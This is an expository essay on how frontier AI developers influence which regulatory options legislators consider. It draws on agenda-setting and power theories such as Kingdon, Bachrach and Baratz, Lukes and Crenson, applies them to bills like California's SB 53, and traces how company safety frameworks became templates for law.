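# How frontier AI developers shape which policy options get considered

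## Frontier developers, policy options and the route to law

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models help decide how governments regulate those models. They publish policy papers, testify before legislatures, answer consultations, hire lobbyists, fund election campaigns and occasionally write bills. Most large industries do the same. Political scientists distinguish influence over a vote from influence over what comes up for a vote. The second kind is much harder to observe, because an option that nobody raises leaves no record of having been excluded. Whether AI companies have this kind of influence is an open question. They disagree among themselves, officials have their own aims, and some company proposals have added options that legislators were not considering.

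### Who the frontier developers are

Laws usually define a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its models. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate groups had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as much, and has no revenue test. In practice, there are few American frontier developers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the six signatories of a voluntary White House accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which owns Elon Musk's AI lab,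 xAI) and Nvidia.

Unlike the other developers, Nvidia earns its money by selling chips to companies that train models, though it also trains its own. A duty to publish a safety plan costs it next to nothing, while a cap on computing power or a ban on exports cuts its sales. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China. Investors gain when a developer's value rises, so open-ended liability or a halt to training threatens them far more than paperwork does. Some investors, including Microsoft and Amazon, also rent computers to the developers and sell AI products of their own.

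Trade associations speak for all their members, which may include firms that want different things. In the public split over SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three more associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

Most AI legislation is about firms that only use AI, which lawyers call deployers. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) sorted 210 industry-focused state bills from 2025 by subject. Frontier and foundation models accounted for 2.9 percent, against 9.6 percent for employment and 8.8 percent for health. A hospital or a bank cares about who pays when a model it bought makes a bad decision, and would often prefer that the developer pay. According to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political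 Opposition* (2026), a federal draft of June 2026 left most deployers outside its direct scope, which removes a large group of potential opponents. So when someone reports that "the tech industry" defeated a measure, it matters which part of the industry did it.

### The agenda and the alternatives

The standard terms for what happens before a vote come from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by John Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. The book draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon defines the agenda as the list of problems that officials and the people around them are paying serious attention to at a given moment, and the alternatives as the solutions they seriously consider for one of those problems. The menu of options is the set of measures under serious consideration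 at a given stage, and it is always much shorter than the list of everything anyone has proposed.

Kingdon found that different people control the agenda and the alternatives. Presidents, members of Congress and the press push problems up the agenda. Specialists, including congressional staff, civil servants, academics and interest-group analysts, work out the alternatives, mostly out of public view. An idea survives among the specialists if it looks technically workable, fits prevailing values and seems affordable and politically acceptable. When a crisis or an election opens what Kingdon called a policy window, proposals that somebody has already worked out have a great advantage, because the window closes soon and there is rarely time to invent new ones. A company could therefore have a great deal of influence over what Congress does about AI even if it has little over whether Congress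 takes up the issue.

Events in 2026 show that AI developers can help put a problem on the agenda without determining which policy options lawmakers propose. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to the statement. Senator Adam Schiff of California also credited industry warnings with helping to raise the problem, and in September he welcomed the fact that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. His own MONITOR Act,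 unveiled by early December, went much further and would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

### Where an option can drop out

A measure has to get through roughly seven stages: problem definition, drafting, committee, amendment, signature, rule-writing and enforcement. It can be dropped at any stage, but only some stages leave a record when that happens.

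Long before anyone writes a bill, somebody has to describe the problem. SB 53 is built around "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A description like this is a policy frame, which is never itself put to a vote but makes some remedies look natural and others irrelevant. If the problem is catastrophe, safety plans and incident reports are obvious remedies, while a tax to compensate displaced workers seems to address a different problem.

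Sponsors leave options out when drafting bills because of what happened to earlier ones. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) compared three state bills from 2025 and found that all three departed from the developer liability in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They attribute the shift towards transparency partly to the controversy over that bill. Political scientists use the term "anticipated reaction" for cases where an official holds back an option because of how a powerful actor is likely to respond. Such cases are very hard to prove, because the option would also be missing from the bill if the sponsor had simply changed his or her mind.

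A bill can die because a committee never acts on it or because it is never scheduled for the floor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September.

Amendments provide the best evidence of influence because anyone can compare a bill's text before and after. Before SB 53's final passage, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they did so to "address opposition concerns".

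A governor can also reshape a bill that has already passed. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a clause barring any release that posed an "unreasonable" risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026. California's law has no such bar, and according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment brought New York neatly into alignment with California.

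Legislatures then leave much of the detail of a statute to agencies. An option can pass every vote and still never take effect because an agency never writes the rule, or because the legislature took away its power to write one. SB 53 at first let the state attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The amended bill instead has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature.

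How much these measures constrain developers depends on enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. The White House accord has even weaker enforcement. Its signatories promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and, as Stan points out, sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

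A company's influence would therefore be hardest to detect in the early stages. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had this in mind when they wrote of "nondecisions" in the 1960s.

### Twelve instruments

Showing that the range of policy options has narrowed requires a list of the options that could have been considered. The table below covers twelve instruments that people inside and outside the industry have proposed for frontier AI, and shows where each stood in early December 2026.

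Three federal texts recur in it. The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). MONITOR is Schiff's bill. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The newest state entry is Illinois, which became the first state to require yearly outside audits under a statute signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European entries rest mainly on the AI Act and the voluntary Code of Practice that spells out its duties for general-purpose models. "Unchecked" means a measure may well exist.

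| Instrument | What it does | US bills | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Developer states which dangers it tests for and how it will respond | Several | California, New York, Illinois | Partly: plan goes to the regulator, with limited publication |
| Incident reporting | Developer tells the state about serious failures | Several | California (15 days), New York and Illinois (72 hours) | Yes |
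| Third-party audit | Outsider checks compliance | Michigan, FRONTIER | Illinois, from 2028 | Partly: outside evaluators under the voluntary code |
| Licensing | Developer needs a licence for advanced models | MONITOR | No | No |
| Pre-release approval | Government clears a model before release | MONITOR; SAFE draft (power to block) | No; voluntary reviews only | No |
| Power to halt a model | Government orders a shutdown or withdrawal | "Kill switch" bill, SAFE draft | No dedicated statute | Yes: restriction, withdrawal or recall |
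| Strict liability | Developer pays for harm without proof of fault | SAFE draft (liability for models' unintended actions) | No frontier-specific rule | Partly: defective products, including software |
| Compute cap | Limit on computing used in training | SAFE draft (limits on "inputs") | No | No |
| Pause | Temporary stop to frontier training | Unchecked | No | No |
| Tax or public ownership | State takes a share of returns or owns capacity | Unchecked | Partly: planned public computing cluster in California | Partly: public supercomputers |
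| Whistleblower protection | Bars retaliation against staff who report dangers | Federal bill, Michigan | California | Yes |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer must carry cover for harm | Unchecked | Unchecked | Not in the AI Act |

American AI laws mostly require disclosure. The three state statutes share nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, with the Illinois audit as the main addition. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer described the leading state proposals as coalescing around transparency, but seventeen months later Hashim and colleagues counted three serious federal bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability.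 The range of options in Congress grew, so any claim that options have narrowed needs to specify when and where.

Some cells in the table are open to dispute. The United States has no statute written for halting a model, but officials have still done it. The Office of Rep. Lieu, promoting the July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in certain emergencies, complains that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models. Sources also disagree about liability. Gluck and colleagues label both SB 53 and the RAISE Act "strict liability", whereas Phillips-Robins and Singer identify liability as something these bills left out. The committee's analysis of SB 53 supports the latter reading, since it describes civil penalties for breaking the law's own rules and no new duty to compensate victims. A count of surviving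 liability bills would therefore depend on whose labels were used.

### Influence, narrowing and harm

Critics of the AI industry often combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that developers have influence, that they narrow the range of policy options considered, and that this narrowing harms the public.

Influence is the easiest to show, since it requires only that officials acted differently because of something a developer did. It can push policy in any direction. If the sponsors' account is right, the July statement on pacing AI development influenced Congress by giving it one more thing to consider.

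Developers narrow the options only if three conditions hold: an option was under consideration or about to be, it was dropped, and it would have stayed if not for the developers. The SB 53 audit requirement easily meets the first two. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because the opponents named in the committee's analysis were trade associations, and the one frontier developer it names supported the bill. An audit requirement also came back within a year in Illinois and passed the legislature there, so the option was delayed, which is a smaller effect than suppression.

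Showing that a narrower set of policy options does harm requires a view about which policies are good. Some of the provisions dropped after SB 1047 had drawn objections on grounds other than cost to developers. SB 1047 would have required cloud computing providers to monitor their customers' AI development, which raised worries about surveillance, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. SB 53 has no such requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. If that is correct, considering few prescriptive rules may not be a loss.

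The term "regulatory capture" tends to blur these distinctions, since it means regulation that an industry has diverted from the public interest to serve its own. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that firms with a concentrated stake in a rule will work harder to influence it than a public whose stake is spread thin. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, add that capture need not involve corruption and often works through expertise, job moves between industry and government, and power over the agenda. Power over the agenda is therefore one possible route to capture, but evidence that developers have it does not establish that capture has occurred.

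A dispute from October 2026 shows why it helps to separate influence, narrowing and harm. After *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, warned that the bill "could slam it shut", referring to the window for AI policy, and forestall stronger regulation while the risks grew. Circulating the draft is evidence of an attempt at influence, the forestalling is a prediction about narrowing, and the growing risks are the case for harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, and within seven weeks the SAFE draft and MONITOR were public. Circulating a weaker text had not prevented stronger proposals from appearing. Because that text was not enacted, the episode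 does not show whether enacting it would have prevented them.

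## Theories of power over what gets considered

The academic study of influence before the vote grew out of a debate about who ran American towns. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people got their way on each subject. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he concluded that no single elite ran the city and that any dissatisfied group could expect to find a politician to speak for it. The view that power is dispersed and open to challenge in this way is called pluralism.

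Dahl's method works well for disputes that are already public. A researcher applying it to SB 53 would list the contested clauses, record which side each company and trade association took, and count how often each one won. In *Power*, first published in 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes (2021) objects that Dahl found the political system open to everyone by studying only the groups that had already entered it. The count would also leave out any demand that never became a proposal.

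### The definition of the alternatives

E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), published a year before Dahl's book, supplied the starting point for this objection. Schattschneider argued that politicians, unlike college debaters, rarely agree on the question before they start debating, because each side gains from phrasing it in its own way. He concluded that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

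Schattschneider also coined the phrase "mobilization of bias" for the way any political organisation makes some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard. In a line that Lukes calls famous, he wrote, "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." This can happen without anyone planning it. The California Assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection analysed SB 53, and such a committee is used to dealing with disclosure duties and civil penalties. A tax to compensate displaced workers would go to another committee, with different staff and habits. To call such an arrangement biased in Schattschneider's sense, a researcher would have to identify the routine, show that it lets some proposals through and blocks others, and show that the same groups repeatedly gain from it.

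Schattschneider also treats politics as a contest over how many people join a fight. The side losing a private dispute wants to involve the public, while the winning side wants to prevent that. The July 2026 statement by AI company employees and chief executives brought more people in, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry only wants to keep the public out.

### The second face of power

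In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used Schattschneider's idea to criticize Dahl, offering what Stone (2006) describes as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. The first face of power, which Dahl studied, is winning when a decision comes up. A person or group exercises the second by reinforcing values and procedures that confine public debate to matters harmless to it. Baumgartner (2016), in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, explains that a political system could therefore have every appearance of democratic debate and still be elitist.

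Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called the practice nondecision-making and took an example from a sociological study of a small town, "Springdale". School administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody rejected their demands because nobody heard them. Bachrach and Baratz concede that the administrators decided to keep quiet, but no decision by anyone else about those grievances had caused them to do so.

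The article also distinguishes several reasons for giving way. Suppose a legislator drops a licensing clause that a developer dislikes from a bill. If she does so because she fears the company will fund her opponent, that is power in the article's strict sense, which requires a conflict, compliance and a feared penalty. If there is no threat and she defers to the engineers' standing, Bachrach and Baratz call it influence, a narrower use of the word than the everyday one. If the company's reasons hold up by her own values, the relationship is one of authority. If the company has disguised its request so that she does not know she is giving way to anyone, it is manipulation.

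The bill looks the same in all four cases, so comparing drafts cannot distinguish the third, which few people would complain about, from the others. Bachrach and Baratz thought a patient observer could infer the reason from the details of the situation, much as courts infer intent from conduct.

Bachrach and Baratz are also more careful about anticipated reactions than most people who use the idea today. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had pointed out that one party often adjusts to another in advance, and they use this to warn against exaggerating power. If a president sends Congress only bills it will like, their passage doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. By the same reasoning, a developer whose proposals keep becoming law may be proposing what legislators already wanted. In a footnote, they add the case of misanticipated reactions, in which someone gives way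 to a wish or threat that doesn't exist. For example, a bill's sponsor could remove an option to placate companies that would have tolerated it.

Lukes recounts that Bachrach and Baratz tightened the definition in their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, where a nondecision became a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This can happen before anyone voices a demand, after it is voiced but before it reaches the body that would decide, or during implementation, when officials can cripple a measure that has already passed. Under this definition, there must be a conflict, even if it is covert, so somebody must have a grievance.

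A committee chair who has a stake in current arrangements and refuses to schedule a licensing bill would be a clear instance. An aide who drafts a licensing clause and deletes it for fear of how developers will react would be another, on the Springdale pattern. An aide who never thought of licensing would not count, because there is no suppressed demand to find.

### Shaping what people want

Lukes calls Dahl's view of power one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional. He argues that both miss the most effective use of power, which is to prevent a conflict from arising. People may accept an arrangement because they cannot imagine another, or because somebody has shaped what they want. Bachrach and Baratz have to presume a genuine consensus wherever they find no grievance, and Lukes thinks this rules out manufactured consensus by definition.

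Lukes defines A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. If B can be mistaken about those interests, someone has to determine what they really are, and an observer who claims to know people's interests better than they do can justify almost anything. Lukes guards against this by defining B's real interests as what B would choose if B were reasonably autonomous and, in particular, free of A's power.

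This sets a high bar for any claim about AI policy. Suppose legislative staff learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them, and come to see safety plans as the natural form of AI law and licensing as eccentric. This would be power of Lukes's third kind only if the staff would prefer something else after learning about the subject from other sources. If they would still favour safety plans, they would simply be agreeing with the companies. Lukes admits that he cannot settle whether honest persuasion is a form of power, since the persuader causes the change of mind but the other person freely accepts the reasons. The same uncertainty applies to much of what companies do in policy papers and hearings.

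Lukes suggests looking for evidence in how people behave when pressure lifts, such as how Czechs reacted when control was relaxed in 1968. The second half of 2026, when much stronger federal AI bills arrived, looks a little like such a moment. But by then legislators had also heard new warnings from inside the companies, and people can change their minds after a warning even if nobody had misled them before. The test works best when pressure changes but information stays the same, which is rare.

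### Dirty air in two steel towns

Lukes cites Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) as proof that inaction can be studied. Crenson asked why many American cities with filthy air had never made it a political issue. He tested the obvious explanations first and found that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could by itself explain the differences between cities.

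He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana, Gary and East Chicago, which were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation.

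Crenson's account of those thirteen years has three stages. For a long time nobody in Gary raised the issue, because people expected US Steel to object and assumed it was powerful. Crenson writes that a "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough. Activists then raised the issue but made no progress for some years. Finally, the threat of state or federal action forced it onto the town's agenda. The company's presumed wishes then shaped the content of the ordinance, although the company took no action on the text. One activist, who remembered executives agreeing that pollution was terrible and then doing nothing either way, said, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!"

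The comparison with East Chicago gives independent grounds for thinking Gary would have acted sooner if US Steel had carried less weight. East Chicago had the same smoke and a similar population, but passed a smoke law thirteen years before Gary did. Without that comparison, Gary's delay might only show that people in steel towns of the 1940s put up with smoke, or that nobody yet knew how to regulate it.

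The two towns differed in party organisation as well as in the number of employers, so comparing them cannot show which mattered more. Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was generally less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, since clean air gives a party machine few favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made pollution more likely to become an issue, because the party could use it to bargain for industrial influence.

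The statistical evidence for these patterns is weak. Lukes notes that the highest correlation was 0.61 and that most were between 0.20 and 0.40, and concludes that Crenson's evidence fits his hypotheses but doesn't give them much support. Lukes also cites another critic, Kenneth Newton, who thought some forms of city government might be bad at handling air pollution regardless of what industry wanted.

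Another difficulty is that Lukes assumes, twice and in passing, that cleaner air would not have cost people their jobs. Residents of a town with one dominant employer have more reason to worry that it would than residents of a town with several. US Steel's position as Gary's dominant employer gave it power, but could also have given residents a sensible reason of their own to keep quiet. Similarly, a California legislator who goes easy on AI developers may be afraid of them, or she may want the jobs and tax revenue they bring to the state.

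Frontier AI looks more like East Chicago than Gary in one respect, since it has several large companies that disagree in public. If Crenson was right about why East Chicago acted first, such disagreement should make regulation more likely. SB 53 passed with Anthropic in favour and trade associations against, which fits that expectation, though it is only one case.

Crenson also found that issues crowd each other out. In cities where industrial development was a prominent concern, dirty air tended to get little attention. A company could benefit from this effect without opposing an AI proposal if legislators were busy with something else, such as the race with China.

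### The trouble with non-events

The pluralists had an answer to this before Crenson published. Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, pointed out in 1963 that for every event, infinitely many other things might have happened instead, so a researcher has to choose which of these non-events to study. In a reply that Lukes quotes at length, Polsby said that researchers could fairly choose outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, and that the methods used in New Haven had a reasonable chance of identifying these outcomes where people had openly pursued them. He thought it unfair to choose outcomes that an outside observer thinks people ought to have wanted, because the observer's own preferences would then decide the result.

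Wolfinger (1971) argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that the concept of nondecisions rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life, that it requires data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable data would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. He also raised a logical problem, which Lukes reports. Suppose a theory predicts that legislators who fear a catastrophe will propose licensing, and they do not. Their inaction is consistent both with somebody having held them back and with the theory being wrong.

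Wolfinger rejected the research programme, but in his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971) he accepted that analysts who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power. He added that he knew of no researcher who disputed this. Dahl himself had counted proposals that went through without opposition as a sign of power.

Geoffrey Debnam's criticism of Bachrach and Baratz is the most useful one for AI policy. *Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) argues that they conflated covert control, where somebody keeps an issue off the agenda, with the mobilisation of bias, where institutions keep it off and nobody in particular is responsible. This bias can even work against the people in charge. Developers exercise covert control if they persuade a committee chair to bury a proposed tax on AI companies before it reaches a hearing. If the tax never reaches a hearing because no committee thinks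 of AI as a tax matter, developers benefit from an outcome they didn't cause.

In reply to the charge of invisibility, Bachrach and Baratz granted in 1963 that a nondecision cannot be seen, but argued that researchers can study the process because the suppressed issue and the rules that work against it are visible. Lukes adds that a thing may have happened even if it is hard to prove. He also argues that a failure to act can have definite consequences, as US Steel's did, if there is good reason to think that acting would have turned out differently.

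Lukes and Debnam disagree about whether power must be intended. Debnam counts a community's inaction as evidence about power only if somebody intended it. Lukes thinks people can exercise power without noticing, provided they could have found out. On his view, a drug company is responsible for dangers it never tested for, but cigarette makers did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. An AI company could likewise crowd out other advice unintentionally, because it is the best-informed witness available. For Lukes, whether this counted as power would depend on whether the company could have known it was doing so.

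These debates leave two tests for a claim that developers kept a policy option from being considered. First, an identifiable person or group must have wanted the option. This requirement answers Polsby's objection that infinitely many policies are never considered. Licensing, audits and strict liability easily meet it, since people have proposed all of them in public. Second, there must be grounds, independent of the theory itself, for thinking the option would have gone further without the developers. Usually that means finding a comparable place or period in which they had less influence, as Crenson did with East Chicago. Such a comparison is harder to find for American AI law, because the same few companies are active in every large state and legislators in one state read the bills of another.

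The researcher then has to identify what held the option back, even if it was only a reputation. A memo, an interview or a deleted clause could provide the evidence. The researcher also has to rule out the obvious rival explanations, starting with the possibility that officials thought the idea was bad.

Lukes also describes a complication that is probably common in practice, in which two actors each do enough to produce a result, so neither makes the difference. Five trade associations opposed the version of SB 53 that contained the audit requirement or sought further amendments. If any one of them could have got the audits removed on its own, the absence of a single opponent would have changed nothing, and a strict "but for" test would find that none of them caused the removal. Lukes would still say that each had exercised power. For questions about an industry as a whole, it makes sense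 to imagine what would have happened without pressure from any of its members.

This has not led to much research on the second face of power. In his course notes, *Questions for week 2, on the classics*, Baumgartner (2014) calls it "one of those arguments that everyone dutifully cites, then ignores", and asks his students to come to class with a study design.

### How opponents keep an issue down

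According to those notes, Schattschneider also does not explain how people widen or contain a conflict. Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross examined containment in *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997). They looked at what opponents do to keep an issue off the agenda. Much of this leaves evidence, so their approach avoids some of the difficulty of studying non-events. The strategies can be roughly ranked by the effort they take, and opponents turn to the harder ones only when the easier ones fail.

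Avoidance takes the least effort. Opponents act as if there were no problem, or treat each complaint as an isolated incident, and they decline to argue with the people complaining. The US Steel executives who nodded and did nothing were using this strategy. It works in opponents' favor because a public quarrel would give the issue the attention they want to deny it.

If the issue keeps growing, opponents dispute the facts, warn that the remedy will hurt ordinary people, or attack the standing and motives of the people who raised it. These attacks take more resources and are easy to document.

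Redefinition means conceding that something is wrong but describing the problem in a way that calls for a milder remedy. For example, a company facing a demand for licensing might agree that dangerous models are a serious problem but describe the danger as a lack of information, so that publishing a report seems the natural remedy. This is the hardest of the three strategies to judge, because the new description may be the better one. Early accounts of a technical problem are often wrong, and companies are well placed to correct them.

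Cobb and Ross's ladder identifies attempts. An attack on a bill is also what ordinary democratic argument looks like, and plenty of attacks fail.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In a 1978 article, the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal modelled control of the agenda as a vote in which one actor, the setter, makes a single proposal and everyone else can only accept it or keep the status quo. They had in mind an agency that wants to spend more public money than the voters do. The reasoning applies equally to an actor that wants less of something, such as regulation.

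Suppose policies are rated for strictness from 0, meaning no regulation, to 10. The legislator with the deciding vote wants 6 and judges every outcome by its distance from 6. Current law is at 1, and the proposer wants 2.

If the proposer offers 2 and nobody can amend it, the legislator votes yes because the offer is 4 points from her ideal and the status quo is 5 points away. The proposer gets what it wanted, and the voting record shows a willing majority. If amendments are allowed, somebody can move to replace 2 with 3, then 3 with 4, and the legislator will support each change until the bill reaches 6, which no amendment can beat.

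If the status quo is 5 instead, it is only 1 point from the legislator's ideal, and she rejects anything outside the range from 5 to 7. The proposer would still like 2, but the best it can get is 5, which it gets by proposing nothing. In general, if the legislator's ideal is *m* and the status quo is *q*, she accepts any offer *x* for which |*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|, and the proposer picks the acceptable point closest to its own ideal. In the table, she is assumed to accept when indifferent.

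| Status quo | Offers the legislator accepts | Result of a take-it-or-leave-it offer | Result with open amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 6 |

The more the legislator dislikes current law, the more power the setter has. If there is hardly any law, she will accept almost any proposal. In the last row, existing rules are stricter than she wants, and the setter can again pull the result well below her ideal, from 8 down to 4. A company that wants weak rules therefore has most to gain from controlling the agenda when current law is either very loose or stricter than the legislator wants.

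All this depends on the offer being final. If the legislator expects a better one next month, she can vote down the 2 and wait. The model also assumes that the setter knows what she wants, that strictness runs along a single scale, and that nobody changes anybody's mind, which rules out Lukes's third kind of power.

A company that drafts a bill lacks the power of an agenda setter, because it cannot introduce the text, schedule a vote or stop anyone from amending it. It needs a gatekeeper, such as a committee chair or party leader, who will advance its text and hold back the others, and it needs limits on amendment. The US House of Representatives can block floor amendments by debating a bill under a closed rule. Leaders can also fold a measure into a large package that members dare not vote down, and voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure. Without such help, a draft at 2 is only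 a starting point for bargaining.

Officials are often much closer to being agenda setters than companies are. Governor Hochul would sign New York's RAISE Act only if it was amended, so legislators had to accept her version or go without the law, unless they could override a veto. Her position was strong because the state had no comparable law to fall back on. Anyone crediting developers with the result would have to show that they influenced her decision.

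Competition also weakens an agenda setter. If a rival brings a proposal at 5 to the floor alongside the setter's proposal at 2, the legislator chooses the 5. Anthropic's draft of October 2026 faced competing proposals and had no gatekeeper with exclusive control.

A company's draft can still matter when legislators can amend it, because a legislator who wants a 6 may lack the time or expertise to move the bill past 3. Turning a wish for stricter rules into workable definitions and thresholds takes expert staff, whom many legislatures lack. The company's text then has the advantage that Kingdon saw in any proposal that is ready when the policy window opens. The company's help resembles what the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

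## How company safety frameworks became the template for law

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published a document explaining how it would test its models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found any. Two years later, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires every large frontier developer to publish a document of the same kind. Each step in between is documented, and most of the documents have known authors, so this requirement is a good case for studying how company practice becomes law.

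### A joint paper on frontier regulation

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the case for regulating the most capable models separately from the rest of AI and proposed rules for them. Eight of its 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, the research arm of the Canadian developer Cohere. A ninth had worked as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six lead authors were employed by developers. None of the authors worked at Anthropic, though they thanked its co-founder Jack Clark in the acknowledgements. According to a note in the paper, no author's employer had endorsed the contents.

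The authors thought self-regulation would probably not be enough. They discussed giving a regulator the power to fine developers and requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one, much as governments license drug makers and banks. They wanted to reserve licences for the riskiest work and thought requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

Their safety standards included a protocol that tied a model's release to its assessed risk. If testers found no severe risk, the developer could release the model without further restrictions. If the results were unclear, it would keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from risky recipients and monitor the model for perhaps a year. A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If no safeguard was good enough, the developer would hold the model back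 and consider deleting it.

A safety framework does much the same job, but each company writes its own, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had in mind shared standards that safety experts, academics and consumer representatives would help set. They still expected those standards to grow out of company practice. Developers would try out safety measures with academics and civil society, some of these would become industry standards, and governments could eventually make them compulsory. They also warned that rules based on private-sector expertise might favour industry. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) referred readers to their paper for an overview of what governments could require of frontier developers.

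### The first company frameworks

In July 2023, the Biden White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models with outside experts and guarding model weights against theft. The commitments did not mention safety frameworks or require the companies to say in advance which test results would make them hold a model back.

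The idea of a responsible scaling policy, and the name, came from ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. Under METR's definition, quoted in AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)?*, the policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current precautions, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared, but credited the non-profit with "originating and spearheading" the broader idea.

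Anthropic modelled its policy loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A level 1 system, such as a program that only plays chess, poses no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Anthropic put its own models of the time at level 2. They showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for making bioweapons, but the information was either too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine could find. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to write its level 4 precautions before its models reached level 3. The policy required it to pause training if its models improved faster than its precautions.

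METR had asked how outsiders could verify that a company was following its policy, and how to prevent the company from changing the policy hastily or in secret. Anthropic relied mostly on internal checks. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance.

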